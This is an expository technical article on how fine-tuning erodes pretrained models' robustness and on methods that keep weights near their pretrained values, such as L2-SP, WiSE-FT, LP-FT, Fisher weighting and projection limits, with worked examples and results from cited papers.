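# Regularizing fine-tuned weights toward their pretrained values

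## What can fine-tuning cost a pretrained model, and how is the loss measured?

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network that has been trained on a large, general dataset and training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The first stage, called pretraining, produces the network's pretrained weights θ0. Fine-tuning starts from θ0 and ends at new weights θ. The fine-tuned network usually works very well on data that resemble the new training set, but it often becomes less accurate on unusual versions of the same task and on other tasks. One family of remedies keeps θ close to θ0 during training, either with a penalty that grows as the weights move away or with a hard limit on how far they can move. It is not obvious that keeping the weights close to θ0 protects what the network learned in pretraining.

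An image classifier consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, usually a single linear layer, which turns the features into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A new task usually brings new classes, so the practitioner attaches a new head, often with random weights. Fine-tuning then updates the encoder and head together. Linear probing is an alternative that takes less compute because it freezes the encoder and trains only the head.

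Much of the research in this area uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that can classify images without a new head. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N mismatched ones. To classify images, the user gives the text encoder a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for every class. The resulting text vectors serve as the weights of a linear head, called the zero-shot classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without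 using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Researchers can measure the loss from fine-tuning against the zero-shot classifier's accuracy at θ0, before any task training.

### An example, and the benchmarks

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the ViT-Base version of CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and four variants. The first row below gives in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on test data from the fine-tuning distribution. The other rows give out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on the same task under a shifted distribution.

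| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.7 | 83.7 | +16.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.4 | 73.8 | +12.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 30.6 | 21.4 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.8 | 43.1 | −13.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 45.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 |

The four OOD columns average 48.6% before fine-tuning and 46.0% after (the paper prints 47.0%, which does not match its own columns). This fall of under three points combines one large gain with two large losses. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) later found the same pattern when fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. ID accuracy rose from 68.3% to 81.3%, while average OOD accuracy fell from 59.4% to 54.1%.

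How the four variants were built partly explains the spread. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built ImageNet-V2 by closely following the original collection procedure, and the shift is so mild that *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists its 10,000 images among the in-distribution tests. ImageNet-R is much further from the original. It has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes (*The Many Faces of Robustness*, 2020), whereas the original annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings" (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021). ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has sketch-like images in all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that are hard to classify. To build it, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) started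 with many downloaded images and removed those that its ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, which left 7,500.

DomainNet varies image style more systematically. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset, which contains about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six domains: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles from an online drawing game. Researchers fine-tune on one domain and test on the rest.

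Corrupted PASCAL-Context tests semantic segmentation, which means assigning a class to every pixel. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images, then tested on copies with added fog, defocus blur, Gaussian noise or changed brightness, each at five severities. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

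WILDS-iWildCam has photographs of 182 animal species from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras absent from the training set. Light, background and the mix of species differ between cameras. *WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Fine-tuning does no harm here because the pretrained model has little accuracy to lose. Yuan and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 classified only 15.2% of the photographs from new cameras correctly, and that plain fine-tuning raised this to 64.1%.

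### Feature distortion

An influential explanation of the loss comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analysed a linear model f(x) = v·Bx, where the matrix B is the encoder and the vector v is the head. For squared error on training inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, the gradient for the encoder is

∇B = 2 Σᵢ (v·Bxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ.

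Every term in the gradient with respect to B ends in xᵢᵀ, the transpose of a training input. If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then xᵢᵀu = 0 for each of them, so the features Bu keep their pretrained values however long training lasts. The features of the training inputs do change, and so does the head, which is applied to every input.

A small example, similar to the paper's two-dimensional one, shows the harm. Suppose the right answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained encoder computes the single feature x₁ + x₂, and every training input has x₂ = 0. A head of 2 is then correct everywhere, and linear probing finds it. Fine-tuning from a head of 0 instead changes both the head and the encoder's coefficient on x₁ until their product reaches 2. With small steps, this happens at a head of about 1.25 and a coefficient of about 1.60. The coefficient on x₂ is still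 1, so an input along x₂ now gets the answer of about 1.25x₂, where 2x₂ is correct. The encoder handles this input as it did before, but the head has adjusted to features that changed only for the training inputs.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, when the pretrained features are good and the test data lie outside the span of the training data, the fine-tuned model's error stays above a fixed bound throughout training, so early stopping cannot eliminate it. In experiments on ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on in-distribution data (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on out-of-distribution data (59.3% against 66.2%). Even when they used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% on that data, against 67.1% for linear probing.

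Both conditions of the theorem matter in practice. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning did better than probing OOD on Living-17, an animal-recognition benchmark (71% against 66%). It also beat probing by almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of the training distribution. The evidence for the mechanism is more modest. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but in a deep network they clearly do not stay fixed as they do in the linear model.

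Absolute accuracies are hard to compare between papers. Kumar and colleagues' linear probe on CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 70.6% on ImageNet-R and 45.7% on ImageNet-A, while Tian and colleagues' probe scored 52.6% and 26.5%. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, the two probes' scores are within about two points of each other. A likely reason is that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 classes, and some evaluations restrict the model's predictions to those classes, which is easier than choosing among 1,000. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does this for ImageNet-R.

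### LP-FT and WiSE-FT

If an untrained head causes the distortion, training the head first should reduce it. LP-FT trains a linear probe on the frozen encoder, then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that probed head. In the numerical case above, the head would start at 2 and the training error would be zero, so fine-tuning would leave the weights unchanged. Across the ten shifts tested by Kumar and colleagues, LP-FT reached 85.7% accuracy ID and 68.9% OOD, better than linear probing or fine-tuning alone. On Living-17, it moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

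Linear probing before fine-tuning (LP-FT) does not always work, though. In Tian and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, it scored 44.7% on ImageNet-R, barely above plain fine-tuning and 12 points below zero-shot CLIP. On a hard task, the model still makes many training errors after linear probing, and the gradients from those errors keep changing the encoder during fine-tuning.

WiSE-FT works after training is over. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune CLIP in the usual way to reach weights θ1, and then average the two models weight by weight:

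θ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1.

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends a mixing ratio α of 0.5 between the pretrained weights θ0 and the fine-tuned weights θ1 when nothing better is known. Averaging works here because θ1 was fine-tuned from θ0 and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally gives a useless network. The final model's distance from θ0 is exactly α times the distance between θ0 and θ1.

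WiSE-FT needs a working head on both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, which CLIP's zero-shot classifier supplies. For models without a zero-shot classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) used a linear-probed model as the starting point. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models, averaging early and late checkpoints to keep the variety of the early checkpoint's answers and the accuracy of the late one.

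### What there is to preserve

"Preserving the pretrained model" can mean at least three things, and success at one does not guarantee the others.

The ImageNet variants measure OOD accuracy on the same task. The simplest measure of loss is the drop in this accuracy from the zero-shot classifier or, where none exists, from a linear probe. Wortsman and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, effective robustness. Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on a shifted test set quite well, and effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on the shifted set exceeds that prediction. A model can therefore lose effective robustness even while its OOD accuracy rises.

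In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) measure the change in ability on other tasks by training separate linear probes on the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders, using another dataset, and taking the difference in accuracy. They avoid zero-shot accuracy because fine-tuning only the image encoder can misalign its features with the text encoder's, even when the classes remain easy to separate.

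By their measure, fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on photographs of house numbers lowered its average score on eight other tasks by 11.1 points, even though training began from the zero-shot head. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the average on seven other tasks by only 1.3 points. ImageNet training can therefore look almost harmless by this measure and still cause a large loss on ImageNet-R, where Tian and colleagues found a drop of 13.7 points with another version of CLIP.

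The features themselves are the third candidate. Feature distance is the average squared difference between the two models' features on a stated set of N inputs,

d = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φθ(xᵢ) − Φθ0(xᵢ)‖²,

where Φ may cover the last hidden layer or, as in the work of Mukhoti and colleagues, several layers at once. Output distance makes the same kind of comparison between the models' final outputs.

The choice of inputs matters a great deal when measuring feature distance. In the numerical case above, the distance is 0.36 for the training input (1, 0) and zero for the input (0, 1), but the model gets only the second wrong. Features can also change greatly without any loss. If fine-tuning rotates them all by the same angle, a newly trained linear probe can undo the rotation.

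### Weight distance and ordinary weight decay

The methods that hold θ near θ0 control none of these three directly. They control weight distance,

‖θ − θ0‖₂ = √( Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ0ⱼ)² ),

taken over one layer or the whole network; some papers call it "deviation". Its great convenience is that it requires no data, only the two sets of weights. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet without any pull toward θ0, the weight distance came to 1.53 for photographs and 0.83 for clipart.

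Most training already includes a penalty on the size of the weights, but this penalty pulls them toward zero rather than toward their pretrained values θ0. Ordinary weight decay adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The gradient of this term is λθ, so at learning rate η it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, regardless of θ0. A weight that was 0.8 after pretraining therefore shrinks even if the new task does not require it to change. With the ImageNet settings of Yuan and colleagues (a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with cosine decay, weight decay of 0.1, and ten epochs in batches of 256), such a weight would lose about 7% of its size.

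Pulling weights toward zero does little harm when training from scratch, because they start out small and random and hold no knowledge. In fine-tuning, it pulls them away from their pretrained values. L2-SP, the simplest of the distance-based methods, instead penalises ‖θ − θ0‖², where θ0 denotes the pretrained weights, so it doesn't pull a weight away from a pretrained value of 0.8.

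## What does the L2-SP penalty do?

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed L2-SP as a replacement for ordinary weight decay during fine-tuning ("SP" stands for "starting point"). Their penalty has two parts, because a network with a new head contains some weights that have pretrained values and some that do not. Training minimises

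J(θ, w) + (α/2)‖θ − θ0‖² + (β/2)‖w‖²,

where J is the loss on the new task, θ stands for the inherited weights and w for the weights of the new head. The coefficient α sets how strongly the penalty pulls the inherited weights toward θ0, and β sets how strongly it pulls the head toward zero. (This α is unrelated to the mixing ratio in WiSE-FT.)

The gradient of the first penalty is α(θ − θ0), so gradient descent with learning rate η removes a fraction ηα of each weight's displacement at every step. The pull is zero at the first step, when the weights still equal θ0, and grows in proportion to the displacement. A weight can move any distance, provided that the move lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty.

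The balance between α and β matters. In the two-dimensional example of feature distortion, fine-tuning left the head at about 1.25 instead of the correct 2. With a small α and β = 0, L2-SP repairs this distortion given enough training. Any head and encoder coefficient on x₁ whose product is 2 fit the training data, but only a head of 2 with a coefficient of 1 also has zero penalty, and that pair is correct along x₂ too. Penalizing the head works against this repair. If α and β are both small and β is a tenth of α, the head settles at about 1.64. If they are small and equal, it settles at about 1.14, which is worse than the 1.25 reached without a penalty.

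Li and colleagues chose both coefficients by cross-validation, training on part of the data and comparing settings on the rest. The best α differed between tasks, but the best β was always 0.01.

### A prior centred on the pretrained weights

L2-SP can also be interpreted probabilistically. When J is a negative log-likelihood, minimising the objective finds the most probable weights given the training data and a Gaussian prior. The prior is centred on θ0 with variance 1/α for each inherited weight, and on zero with variance 1/β for each weight in the head. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) describe this model in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* and trace it to a 2006 method by Chelba and Acero for restoring capital letters in text. Because they average the loss over n training examples, a prior with variance s corresponds to α = 1/(ns), so the same prior gives a weaker penalty as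 the training set grows.

The statistical idea behind it dates to the 1950s, when Charles Stein showed that pulling several noisy estimates toward a fixed target can reduce their total error. This technique, called shrinkage, adds some bias but reduces variance. *Ridge regression* usually shrinks coefficients toward zero, but *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) uses a version that shrinks them toward any chosen target, which corresponds to a normal prior centered on that target.

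How much does a good target help? Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2020), in *A baseline regularization scheme for transfer learning with convolutional neural networks*, the journal version of their paper, worked out the bias and variance for linear regression with orthonormal predictors. With p coefficients, noise variance σ² and a target at squared distance D from the true coefficients, their expressions add up to an expected squared error of

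(pσ² + α²D) / (1 + α)².

The best α is pσ²/D, which gives an error of pσ²D/(pσ² + D). When pσ² = 1, the error without a penalty is 1. If the pretrained coefficients lie at D = 0.25 from the truth and zero lies at D = 4, the best pull toward the pretrained coefficients cuts the error to 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the best pull toward zero.

Even a poor target helps a little in this model, as long as α is well chosen. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for nonlinear models, where the target need not be correct but closer targets give larger improvements. The analogy with deep networks is loose because many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so there is no single set of true weights to be close to.

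### How far the weights move in each direction

L2-SP does not shrink every movement by the same amount. To see why, approximate the task loss near its minimum θ̂ by a quadratic,

J(θ) ≈ J(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue h measures how sharply the loss curves along its direction. Adding the penalty and setting the gradient to zero gives

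H(θ − θ̂) + α(θ − θ0) = 0.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, this becomes h(θ − θ̂) + α(θ − θ0) = 0, and therefore

θ = [h/(h + α)] θ̂ + [α/(h + α)] θ0.

The solution is a weighted average of the task optimum and the pretrained value. (The appendix to the 2018 paper leaves out the half in the penalty; the journal version restores it.)

Suppose α = 1 and the loss has one steep direction with h = 10 and one flat direction with h = 0.1. L2-SP moves 10/11 (0.91) of the way from θ0 to the task optimum in the steep direction and 0.1/1.1 (0.09) of the way in the flat one. If the task optimum lies one unit from θ0 in each direction, moving all the way would lower the loss by 5 in the steep direction and by 0.05 in the flat one. L2-SP obtains over 99% of the first gain and about 17% of the second. WiSE-FT would apply the same mixing ratio to both directions.

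This is sensible for the new task, since the weights stay near their pretrained values in directions that have little effect on the new task's loss. But H describes only that loss. If a steep direction also matters a lot to what the network learned in pretraining, L2-SP will still allow most of the change along it.

### The comparison with early stopping

Stopping training early also keeps the weights near θ0. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. On the same quadratic loss, gradient descent with very small steps covers a fraction 1 − e^(−ht) of the way to the task optimum in a direction with curvature h. At t = 1, the fraction is above 0.999 in the steep direction and 0.095 in the flat one, close to L2-SP's 0.91 and 0.09.

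Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, made the comparison precise for linear regression. They matched a stopping time t to a ridge penalty of strength 1/t and proved that early stopping's expected error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. Their analysis covers the usual penalty, which pulls coefficients toward zero, but a pull toward θ0 reduces to the same case when the coefficients are measured as differences from θ0.

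The two methods give different results when training runs longer. By t = 50, unpenalised training has covered more than 99% of the distance even in the flat direction, whereas L2-SP still settles at 9%. The approximation is rough for deep networks, and experiments are needed to determine whether an explicit penalty adds anything to a limited training run.

### The 2018 experiments

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-101, a convolutional network, on several image datasets, starting from weights pretrained on either ImageNet or Places 365, a large collection of scene images. Each run used 9,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a batch size of 64, and they averaged the results of five runs. The baseline, L2, was ordinary weight decay toward zero, also tuned by cross-validation.

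The table gives accuracy on the new task and the points lost on the original task. The source dataset was Places 365 for MIT Indoors, a scene dataset, and ImageNet for the others. Caltech 256 contains general objects, and the number after its name is how many training images were used per class.

| Target dataset | Target accuracy, L2 (%) | Target accuracy, L2-SP (%) | Source loss, L2 (points) | Source loss, L2-SP (points) |
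|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256 (30) | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256 (60) | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP did better on both measures in every row. The gain on Caltech 256 was larger with 30 images per class than with 60, as expected if a prior matters most when data are scarce.

The Dogs result needs a correction because, according to the 2020 version, the original Stanford Dogs test images are part of ImageNet, so the pretrained network had already seen them. With test images from ImageNet's validation set instead, accuracy was 66.3% with L2 and 74.9% with L2-SP. This gap is wider than the original one, but the task is unusually favourable to staying close to θ0 because ImageNet already includes the same 120 breeds.

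Li and colleagues measured source accuracy by putting the original head back on the fine-tuned encoder without retraining the head. This is a strict test of forgetting, because the old head would fail even if fine-tuning had only rotated the features. Some of the 24.1 points lost on Places 365 could therefore reflect a mismatch between the features and the head rather than lost information.

A second measurement was R², the share of variance in each unit's fine-tuned activations that its pretrained activations account for. After fine-tuning on Dogs with L2-SP, R² was close to 1 in the first layers and declined to about 0.6 in the deepest. With L2, changes were already visible in the first layers, and R² fell to low values in the last ones. Staying closer to θ0 therefore went with better-preserved features here, although the last layers still changed considerably.

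L2-SP does not always preserve performance on the source task. The 2020 version added Foods-101, which has 750 training images for each of 101 kinds of food. L2-SP raised target accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell 64.5 points from 76.7%, almost as much as the 68.6-point drop with L2. Li and colleagues suggest that food photographs differ so much from ImageNet that the compromise lies far from the pretrained weights. The tuning procedure may also have contributed, since it selected α only for accuracy on the new task.

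They also compared L2-SP with freezing, which fixes the first layers at θ0 and trains the rest. Freezing improved L2 fine-tuning considerably on Dogs and Caltech 256, but even the best number of frozen layers did not match L2-SP with every layer trained. Adding freezing to L2-SP helped little. Finding the right number of layers to freeze also takes many training runs, whereas α is a single number and accuracy varied smoothly with it.

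L2-SP had the same advantage in semantic segmentation. On Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, it improved mean intersection over union by 0.3 to 1.8 points for all six network configurations in the 2020 paper.

These experiments all measured transfer to a new task or retention of the old one. None tested the new task under a shifted distribution, where later work found L2-SP much less impressive.

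### Fisher weighting, L1 and group lasso

L2-SP charges the same price for moving any inherited weight. An obvious refinement is to charge more for weights that matter to the original task:

(α/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θ0ⱼ)².

Here Fⱼ is the diagonal Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the pretrained model's predictions are to weight j. It is the squared derivative of each class's log-probability with respect to the weight, averaged over source images and over classes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. The penalty comes from *elastic weight consolidation*, a method for learning a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones.

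*Recall and Learn* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2020) shows how the two penalties are related. If θ0 minimises the pretraining loss, a quadratic approximation around θ0 that ignores interactions between weights gives the Fisher-weighted penalty. Replacing all the Fⱼ with one constant then gives L2-SP, which therefore approximates the pretraining loss as if it were equally sensitive to every weight.

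That assumption is crude, yet the Fisher version did not raise target accuracy. Li and colleagues measured 84.0% on MIT Indoors with the Fisher version and 84.2% with plain L2-SP, and 85.1% on Dogs with both. One reason is that Fisher information measures importance for the source task, and preserving that task does not itself improve target accuracy. Another is that the Fisher values on ImageNet were high and varied widely in the first layers, but most of those in later layers fell within one order of magnitude, according to the 2020 version of the paper. The Fisher penalty therefore behaved much like L2-SP with a stronger penalty on the first layers.

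Fisher weighting did help with retention. It reduced the loss of source accuracy by about half a point on the original four tests and by 11.3 points on Foods-101, where plain L2-SP had done badly.

Two other variants can keep some weights at their pretrained values. L1-SP penalises the sum of absolute displacements, α Σⱼ|θⱼ − θ0ⱼ|. Its pull does not weaken as a weight approaches its pretrained value, so it can hold individual weights there. The group-lasso version groups all the incoming weights of a convolutional channel, so it can freeze a whole filter. Both did worse than L2-SP, and in one Caltech 256 test with Places 365 as the source they also did worse than ordinary weight decay. The comparison may be unfair, because their gradients jump at θ0, where fine-tuning begins, and Li and colleagues had to smooth the penalties to train with them.

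### Later tests of the accuracy gain

Later work found that the benefit depends heavily on the dataset. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) reported large gains from a more elaborate prior, whose centre and covariance are both learned from pretraining. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it reported an error of 27% with 1,000 training images, against 36% for standard fine-tuning. When Harvey and colleagues repeated the comparison and carefully tuned every method, standard fine-tuning alone reached an error of about 19%.

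Their study also included L2-SP, the plain prior centred on θ0. The next table compares it with a prior centred on zero. Training starts from the same ResNet-50 weights in both cases, and each figure is an average over three random training sets.

| Dataset | Training images per class | Centred on zero (%) | Centred on θ0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 80.9 | 81.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 10 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
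| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 10 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 1 | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 10 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 85.7 | 85.9 |

L2-SP typically gains about one point. Aircraft is a striking exception with ten images per class, but not with fifty. L2-SP did far worse on Pets with one image per class. That training set had only 37 images, about seven of which were used for tuning, so a badly chosen coefficient is one possible cause.

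How well L2-SP works also depends on the target task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay on datasets unlike ImageNet, and that smaller values of α generally worked better. The shrinkage formula may explain why. When good weights for the new task lie far from θ0, the best α is small and the penalty helps little.

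### Two ways to apply the penalty with Adam

With plain stochastic gradient descent, adding the penalty to the loss is equivalent to subtracting ηα(θ − θ0) from the weights as a separate step. The two methods differ with Adam and its variant AdamW, which most recent fine-tuning uses. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), then changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

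If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient goes through this division too. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) pointed out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that, under ordinary weight decay, weights with large gradients therefore get a weaker pull. Their alternative, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of m and v and applies the decay separately. Recent work such as *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) draws the same distinction.

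The same L2-SP coefficient α can have very different effects depending on whether the penalty's gradient passes through Adam or is applied as a separate step. Suppose α = 0.001 and two weights are each 0.1 away from their pretrained values, with typical gradients of 0.1 and 0.001. The penalty's gradient is 0.0001 for both. If it passes through Adam, it moves the first weight back by about 0.001η and the second by about 0.1η, a hundred times as much. If it is applied separately, it moves each weight back by 0.0001η.

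Adding the penalty to the loss and applying it as a separate step also lead to different solutions. Suppose for simplicity that Adam's divisor for each weight stays fixed at s. Adding the penalty to the loss does not move the minimum of the L2-SP objective, because dividing a gradient by a positive number does not change where it equals zero. A separate step stops where the task gradient plus αs(θ − θ0) is zero, which is the minimum for a penalty of strength αs. Loshchilov and Hutter proved the corresponding result for decay toward zero, but cautioned that the divisors change at every step in real training.

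In the earlier example, the steep and flat directions have h = 10 and h = 0.1. If each is a single weight whose divisor s happens to equal h, the weight on the task optimum, h/(h + αs), is 0.5 for both, instead of 0.91 and 0.09. With the separate step, the steep direction therefore no longer stays closer to the task optimum than the flat one.

Loshchilov and Hutter reported that the separate step gave a 15% relative improvement in test error when training from scratch, but it is less clear which version works better for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues built a separate pull toward θ0 into an optimizer called RecAdam. With BERT-base, it beat ordinary fine-tuning on seven of eight language-understanding tasks, by 1.1 points on average. But RecAdam also shifts gradually from the penalty to the task loss, and their runs started from random weights rather than from θ0, so the result does not isolate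 the effect of the separate step.

In the paper that introduced selective projection decay, Tian and colleagues describe L2-SP as a separate step and discuss two forms of it. The exact form subtracts ηα(θ − θ0), where θ is the weights before Adam's update. Their form subtracts ηα(θ̃ − θ0), where θ̃ is the weights just after it. The only difference in the result is that their form multiplies Adam's step by 1 − ηα. Neither form includes the penalty's gradient in Adam's averages.

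Their reported results are hard to reconcile with that description. At their learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and their largest coefficient, 0.1, each separate step closes two millionths of the gap to θ0, or about 2% over 10,000 steps. Yet when they fine-tuned on DomainNet's clipart images, this coefficient cut the weight distance from 0.59 to 0.03. They may have used a stronger form of the penalty, such as one added to the loss.

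Another mistake is to leave ordinary weight decay on. A pull of strength α toward θ0 and one of strength λ toward zero combine into a single pull toward αθ0/(α + λ). If α and λ are equal, the combined penalty pulls each weight toward half its pretrained value. Harvey and colleagues found such a double penalty in the code for *Pre-Train Your Loss* and removed it.

### Memory and computation

Li and colleagues estimate that the L2-SP penalty accounts for less than 1% of the operations in a ResNet-101 training step. It adds no computation when the finished network is run.

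The penalty mainly increases memory use, because training must keep a copy of θ0. Adam already stores four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and the two running averages), so adding a fifth increases that memory by a quarter. At 32-bit precision, the copy takes about 92 megabytes for a ResNet-50 encoder with 23 million weights and 28 gigabytes for a language model with 7 billion. The Fisher version needs one more number per weight and access to source data.

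LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, avoids the extra copy of the weights. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. Tian and colleagues note that ordinary weight decay can then replace L2-SP, because it pulls the new matrices toward zero. The two penalties are not identical, since weight decay penalises the size of each matrix separately, while L2-SP penalises the size of their product.

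## How do projection methods learn a distance limit for each layer?

L2-SP sets no upper limit on how far a weight can move, but projection methods do. Each layer has a projection radius γ, and if an ordinary training step takes the layer's weights further than γ from θ0, the method pulls them back. If θ̃ stands for the weights just after the ordinary step, the projected weights are

θ = θ0 + (θ̃ − θ0) / max(1, ‖θ̃ − θ0‖₂ / γ).

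Within the radius γ, the divisor is 1 and the weights stay where the step put them. Beyond it, the displacement keeps its direction but shrinks to length γ. Suppose a layer has two weights that start at θ0 = (1, 2), and a step takes them to (1.6, 2.8). The displacement, (0.6, 0.8), has length 1. A radius of 0.5 halves it and puts the weights at (1.3, 2.4). A radius of 1.5 leaves the weights at (1.6, 2.8).

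### When a penalty and a limit are equivalent

An L2-SP step, applied separately from the optimizer, removes a fraction ηα of the layer's displacement from its pretrained weights. A projection removes the fraction 1 − γ/‖θ̃ − θ0‖ if the layer is outside its radius, and nothing otherwise. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, a method for fine-tuning robot-control models, note that the two steps are identical when these fractions are equal. In the example, the projection removes a fraction of 0.5, which matches a penalty with α = 50 at a learning rate of 0.01. If the next step leaves the layer at a distance of only 0.51, the fraction falls to about 0.02 and the matching α to about 2. A fixed radius therefore acts like a penalty whose strength changes at every step and is zero inside the radius.

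A penalty and a limit can also lead to the same final weights. In the earlier quadratic example, L2-SP with α = 1 moves the weights 0.91 units in the steep direction and 0.09 in the flat one, a total distance of 0.914 from θ0. Minimising the task loss under a limit of γ = 0.914 gives the same point. When the loss is convex, every penalty strength has a matching limit, but which limit matches depends on the task. If both curvatures were ten times larger, L2-SP with the same α would move the weights 1.11 units from θ0, while the limit would still hold them at 0.914.

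Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, argued that this equivalence fails in practice for deep networks. It holds only at a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero. Practitioners usually stop training when validation accuracy levels off, often while the training loss is still falling. By then, the penalty may not have enforced the distance limit it implies, whereas a projection enforces its limit at every step. When Gouk and colleagues fine-tuned on Oxford-IIIT Pets, projection left many layers exactly at their limits. The penalty also shortened the distances but did not hold the layers to a common boundary.

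### MARS-SP and the maximum-row-sum norm

The same paper replaced Euclidean distance with one based on the maximum absolute row sum (MARS) of a matrix:

‖W‖∞ = maxⱼ Σᵢ |Wⱼᵢ|.

Each row of a layer's weight matrix computes one output unit. If no input to the layer exceeds 1 in absolute value, changing a row's weights changes that unit's pre-activation value by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the row. The maximum absolute row sum (MARS) distance from the pretrained matrix is therefore the most that any unit's pre-activation value can change on such inputs.

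Suppose fine-tuning changes a layer's two rows by (0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The absolute values in each row sum to 0.4 and 0.2, so the MARS distance is the larger sum, 0.4. With a limit of 0.2, the projection halves the first row's change to (0.15, −0.05) and leaves the second row alone. An L2 projection would shrink both rows by the same factor. For the first row, the nearest point that satisfies the limit is (0.2, 0). Finding it takes a sequential algorithm that runs poorly on graphics processors, so Gouk and colleagues instead rescale each row that exceeds the limit.

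Gouk and colleagues call the projection MARS-PGM and a penalty on the same distance MARS-SP, but the later TPGM and FTP papers call the projection MARS-SP. MARS-PGM has two radii to tune, one shared by every pretrained layer and one for the new head.

The choice of norm came from a generalization bound, a guarantee on how far the error on new data can exceed the training error. With probability 1 − δ,

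test loss ≤ training loss + (4√(log 2d) · cρC/√m) · Σⱼ(Dⱼ/Bⱼ) · Πⱼ 2Bⱼ + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

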